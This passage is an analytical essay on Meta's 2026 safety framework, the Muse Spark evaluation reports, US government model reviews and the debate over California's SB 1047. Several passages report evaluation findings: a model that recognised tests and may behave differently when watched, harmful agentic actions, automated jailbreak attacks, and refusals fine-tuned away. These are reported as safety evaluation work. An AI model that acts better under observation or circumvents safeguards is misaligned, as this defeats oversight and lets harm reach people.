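Some of these limits are lenient. A model could give unsafe answers to more than half of the disguised requests and still meet the 40% figure. Another example allows a score of up to 50% on Agentic Misalignment, a test of how often a model takes harmful actions when working as an agent. Muse Spark scored 47.7%. The limit applies only to models with certain advanced abilities, and Meta may have chosen it for good reasons. But Meta published it the day before launch, and it is only just above the new model's score, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

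### Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is the first the company published under the new rules. Meta rated the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, partly because the model performed well above human experts on tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory work. Meta rated the other two areas moderate or lower. After adding safeguards, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower in all three areas and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

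According to the report, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Meta looked for this effect and found it in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch.

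Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Meta now offered the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools and write their own instructions for it. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta kept the high rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and could not rule out a high rating for cybersecurity either.

The cyber result was close to the threshold for high risk. The model solved 97% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises, given ten attempts at each, so it had to take the harder tests. These included ten simulated attacks on networks of several machines, much like the break-in described above. Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of the ten, in one of 20 attempts, while its predecessor had completed none. One of Meta's examples of high risk is a model that completes at least one such attack within ten attempts without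 setting off an alarm. A random ten of the 20 attempts would include the successful one half the time. Meta adopted the high designation as a precaution.

Muse Spark 1.1 would probably have received a lower cyber rating under the 2025 rules. It succeeded in 0.5% of attempted network attacks, compared with 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same attacks. Its uplift might therefore have looked negligible for people who already had those models. The new wording seems to have changed how Meta treated the model.

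Meta then added safeguards, including refusals, filters and monitoring for persistent misuse, and released the model with a final rating of moderate or lower. The evidence is strongest for biology, where the protected system refused 97.7% of dangerous requests in an outside benchmark, and 96.8% when they came with common tricks, far above Meta's example minimums.

To test its cybersecurity safeguards, Meta used an automated attacker that kept rewriting its prompts in response to the model's answers. The attacker obtained forbidden help from the protected system on 3.9% of a set of severe requests. That rate is low, but Meta has published no threshold for judging whether it is low enough. Meta also withheld part of its list of safeguards, reasonably arguing that describing them would make them easier to defeat, and acknowledged that the whole industry has yet to solve jailbreaks of this kind.

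Filters and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model on its own servers, so its recent move away from open weights has made the framework easier to satisfy. If Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, it would have to test what people could do by retraining the model, and the July rating would no longer be enough.

### Testing by the US government

Meta decided on these ratings itself. Government review is available in the United States, where an executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 23 June, The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, and that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to do so. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security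 concerns rise* (2026) added that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on tests of unreleased models, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to give it early access.

Meta told Reuters that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon. Stanciuc (2026) cautioned in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that the account relied on the newspaper's reporting, which cited four unnamed people, and that Meta had not publicly confirmed the exchanges. She described the reviews as voluntary "at least in name".

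Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 sixteen days after the Times report. In the governance section of its evaluation report, the company described giving a small group of external users early access but did not mention a government review. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced a signed agreement since.

The testing programme also lacks transparency. The White House finalised its framework for the tests in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the independence of the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, whose staff had been reporting informally to a White House office. These reports came after June, so they can't explain why Meta was the last to agree, though such conditions might make a company hesitate to hand over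 unreleased models.

The episode weakens the view that Meta refused to sign the Code only because it objects to European overreach, because Meta was also slower than its rivals to accept voluntary outside testing in the United States, under an administration that has generally been friendly to the industry. But Meta said it intended to sign the testing agreement, and a delay over contract terms is much less serious than a refusal.

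### The framework and the Code's safety chapter

The 2026 framework has a lot in common with the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Under either, Meta sets its own risk thresholds, tests a model before release, deploys it only if the remaining risk is acceptable, protects the weights, and reports on the results. Meta also used an outside evaluator for Muse Spark, although its framework calls for external experts only "where appropriate". Because Meta does all this voluntarily, it can't easily argue that the core of the chapter is unworkable, though it can still object to particular additions. Most of these practices were already in the 2025 version, which Meta published months before Kaplan announced the refusal, but Meta didn't promise a report on each new frontier model until 2026.

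The framework is narrower than the Code. It does not cover harmful manipulation, and it leaves radiological and nuclear weapons for further research because Meta considers materials, rather than information, the main obstacle to building them. Its computing threshold is ten times the one in the AI Act, so Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, though Meta's separate capability test could still cover a model of that size. Meta promises to report critical incidents "as appropriate" but sets no deadlines. It can also remove trade secrets from its published reports and has not committed to giving a regulator the full versions, whereas signatories of the Code must give a regulator their full frameworks.

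Meta enforces the framework itself. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, judge the safeguards and approve the release. Meta is developing a whistleblowing procedure under which employees' reports of violations of the framework would go to the same two officials and an internal governance team. Meta's board oversees compliance, but it answers to shareholders. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Meta writes the thresholds and can revise them by publishing a new version with a justification, as it did in April 2026. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can enforce the AI Act against Meta even though the company has not signed the Code.

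## The argument that binding rules on open models protect large companies

Meta's objection to binding rules is partly about competition. It argues that such rules entrench large companies by protecting them from smaller rivals and open-weight models. Although Meta is one of those large companies, its argument is understandable given its position in 2023 and 2024, when it gave its models away while its main rivals sold access to theirs.

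The argument's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Meta opposed in 2024, is a good test of the argument.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun has made the case in testimony, interviews and social media posts. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Fear of an AI catastrophe is premature. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that language models had limited ability to reason. A child can learn to clear the dinner table, he pointed out, but domestic robots could not.
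2. Rules on research and development fall hardest on open releases. In a 2023 post, reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he told researchers who had warned of disaster that they were giving "ammunition to those who are lobbying for a ban on open AI R&D".
3. Small firms and researchers depend on open releases, because they would struggle to build such models themselves.
4. Such rules therefore concentrate power. If the warnings succeed, he wrote in the same post, "a small number of companies will control AI".
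5. Governments should regulate products that use AI and leave research and development alone, a position that The Decoder also reported.

LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He attributed their calls for regulation to a "superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

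The first premise is harder to defend now, because in 2026 Meta itself rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Progress in household robots was also a poor measure of this danger, since a model that can't clear a table can still help someone make a weapon. But the rest of the argument can hold without that premise. Even if the danger is real, concentrated control of AI is still a drawback, and lawmakers have to weigh the two.

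LeCun was also less absolute in the Senate than in his posts. He testified that not every model can or should be open, and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and standards for adversarial testing. It is not clear that he would object to a law that only required testing.

In November 2025 LeCun confirmed that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. Days earlier he had told a US senator alarmed by an AI-run hacking campaign that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating the senator and wanted to regulate open models out of existence. He has kept this view since leaving and has criticised American developers for closing their models, so he evidently did not hold it just because Meta employed him, though he now has his own start-up to protect.

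### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the compute threshold.

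| What a company does | Its position under the final bill |
|---|---|
| Trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, costing over $100 million | All the duties of a developer |
| Fine-tunes such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million | All the duties of a developer |
| Fine-tunes such a model for less than $10 million | No developer duties |
| Builds a product on someone else's model | No developer duties |

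Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

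The attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Wiener had softened the bill considerably by then. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Penalties now applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener dropped a proposed regulatory agency and the threat of perjury charges. Developers now had to take "reasonable care". Earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance", a stricter standard that is hard to meet when nobody can predict everything a model will do. The amendments also added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

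### Meta's letter and the other opponents

Before those changes, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained to Wiener in a five-page letter that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He wrote that no benchmarks existed for the bill's safety tests and that the bill would discourage "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also included Wiener's reply: "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing."

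Sherman had a point about benchmarks, since Meta's own framework still had no numerical thresholds in February 2025. But the bill did not require a particular score. Developers could choose their own tests but had to take reasonable care, and a court could compare a developer's protocol with those of similar developers.

Most large developers opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) counted "a wide swath of Big Tech" among its critics, along with venture capitalists, start-ups, LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Google and OpenAI both opposed it. OpenAI argued for federal action instead and, by Wiener's account, did not criticise any specific provision (rebuttal summarised by Longterm Wiki). Anthropic proposed amendments, got several of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. xAI's Elon Musk supported the bill.

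This line-up is some evidence against the entrenchment argument, because companies usually welcome a law that protects them. But it doesn't refute the argument, since a company that sells access to closed models could dislike the paperwork and still gain if Meta stopped offering free models.

Opponents of the bill who have less to gain from entrenchment are more persuasive. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the AI industry was already "closed and consolidated in the hands of a few large, tech companies" and warned that the bill would make this worse. Mozilla also wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them for others to download (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024). They supported the bill's aims but wanted it changed so that it would not harm the open-source community.

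### The direct effect and the indirect one

SB 1047 would not have burdened small companies with compliance work, because its developer duties applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computation to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one that the bill already covered. Supporters made this argument in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which added that many leading developers were already doing tests similar to those the bill required. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) nevertheless told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". A well-funded start-up could eventually cross one of these thresholds, but by then it would have enough money to pay an auditor.

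The indirect effect is harder to dismiss. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, written in July 2024, explained it by considering what Meta would likely do. Suppose Meta trains a model above the threshold, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, and publishes the weights. Someone downloads them, fine-tunes the refusals away at little cost, and uses the result in a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. The attorney general could then sue Meta. Anticipating this, Meta's lawyers would advise the company to keep the weights private, and start-ups that cannot afford to train their own models would lose the best free one available to them. The market would then likely have strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

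The August amendments made this less likely. Meta would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the attack, so it would not be liable if the attacker could have done just as well without the model. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported Wiener's assurance that developers would not be responsible for an open model that someone else had effectively turned into a different one.

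However, one amendment may have increased the pressure on Meta. Under the bill, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties, and Consumer Watchdog noted that responsibility would rest with the original model's developer. This protected small firms but left the large developer as the only party with duties, and a cautious company in that position would stop publishing weights.

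The final text oddly defines a "derivative" to include a copy whose fine-tuning stays below the computing threshold but costs *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that had caused concern. It looks like a drafting mistake, and Meta could not have relied on it, because the safety protocol still had to address the risk that people would remove a model's safeguards.

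The more dangerous a model is, the less the indirect effect counts against the bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". This is right for a model that would help to kill thousands of people. It is less convincing for a model whose weights make some cyberattacks easier but also help many more people defend their systems. Understanding AI compared this to trucks, which nobody would ban just because they can carry bombs, and doubted that the bill let a developer weigh benefits against harms. The later "reasonable care" standard probably gave Meta more room to argue that a model's benefits justified its release, since ordinary negligence law considers the burden of taking a precaution.

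The indirect effect also depends on a prediction about what Meta would do, and Meta had an interest in making that prediction sound likely. A company that withholds a product in one place can use that decision as evidence against regulation elsewhere. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, cited Meta's decision to withhold multimodal models from Europe in her letter against the bill (House Science Committee (2024)).

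### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it applied to models because of their size and cost, regardless of their use. He wrote that small specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was deployed in a high-risk setting.

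The last complaint resembles LeCun's fifth premise. But Newsom's veto message does not mention open-source models or market concentration, and his main objection works against LeCun's argument, because a law that applied to any model with dangerous abilities would cover smaller developers, whom SB 1047 exempted. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

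### Evidence from European data protection law

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can measure what it would have done to competition. But economists have good data on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which critics also accused of entrenching large companies and which began to apply in May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps halved in the quarters after the law took effect. In the paper's model of the market, the law reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

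In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the GDPR began to apply, the websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated.

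Market concentration can rise even when no company gains a customer. Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 customers. The usual index of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, is 0.38. If the smallest vendor loses ten customers and the other two keep theirs, the index rises to 0.43, an increase of 14%.

Much of the increase in the study came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook, so Meta's relative position improved under the kind of European law it criticises. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

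These results show that rules can favour large companies, but they are weak evidence about the effects of SB 1047. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data. A two-person app developer and Google both need a lawful basis for using that data, and the legal work takes a much larger share of the small developer's income. SB 1047 spared small developers this burden by setting spending thresholds of $10 million and $100 million. Under the GDPR, websites may also have kept the big vendors because those vendors seemed legally safer. SB 1047 gave companies no duties for merely building on a model, so they had less reason to prefer a large developer.

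Neither study tested the indirect effect, in which a large company withdraws something that small companies use. The closest evidence is what Meta has done since.

### Meta's conduct since the veto

In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the California State Senate press release, Wiener's office presented it as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law.

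AllMind AI's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* lists Meta and Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53 and attributes their support to the bill's focus on transparency instead of liability. Meta's statement was more reserved, calling the bill a step towards balanced regulation that could still be improved. Still, Meta's different responses to the two bills suggest that it objects more to liability than to binding rules in general. That fits the indirect form of the entrenchment argument, since SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their weights.

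Meta's lobbying in Washington fits this argument less well. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The ban would probably have blocked SB 53, including its exemptions for small companies.

Meta then began spending heavily on state politics, putting $20 million into a California political committee in 2025 and starting a national one. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on that year's state elections, supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry. Start-ups cannot spend on this scale. If regulatory capture means large companies shaping the rules in their own interest, lobbying for weak rules can also be capture. Meta could reply that its interests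 and those of start-ups coincide on open models.

They coincided less after April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already written in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Meta also had a commercial reason for withholding the weights, since it had reorganised its research to build proprietary models that it could charge for, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review.

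The safety reason is respectable and close to the one behind SB 1047. But the indirect argument predicted that a liability law would make Meta act this way, and Meta did so without one. Start-ups that rely on a large company's free models can lose them whenever that company's plans change.

Meta partly reversed course in August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). The same day, Zuckerberg rejected the view that the dangers of AI justify leaving it in the hands of a few (*The Future is for Everyone*). He called for lower barriers to open models in the United States so that they could compete with Chinese ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). He also promised that Meta's independent board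 would approve the safety criteria for releases (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with him about the value of open models. But Lane told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, even fully open ones.

The larger release came on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of which are used for each token. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights are open, and found that it met the company's thresholds for release. The licence has "limited commercial terms" and is free for many developers, so some will have to pay or ask for permission.

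SB 1047 might not have covered even this model. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the usual estimate of training computation counts the active ones:

6 × (4.2 × 10^10) × tokens = 10^26 FLOP, so tokens ≈ 4 × 10^14

Meta has not said how much text it used, but 400 trillion tokens would be about 25 times what it used for Llama 3.1 405B. Later stages of training add to the total, and Muse Spark Open may have had many. Even so, Meta could probably have published the most capable American open-weight model of 2026 without the bill's liability rules applying.
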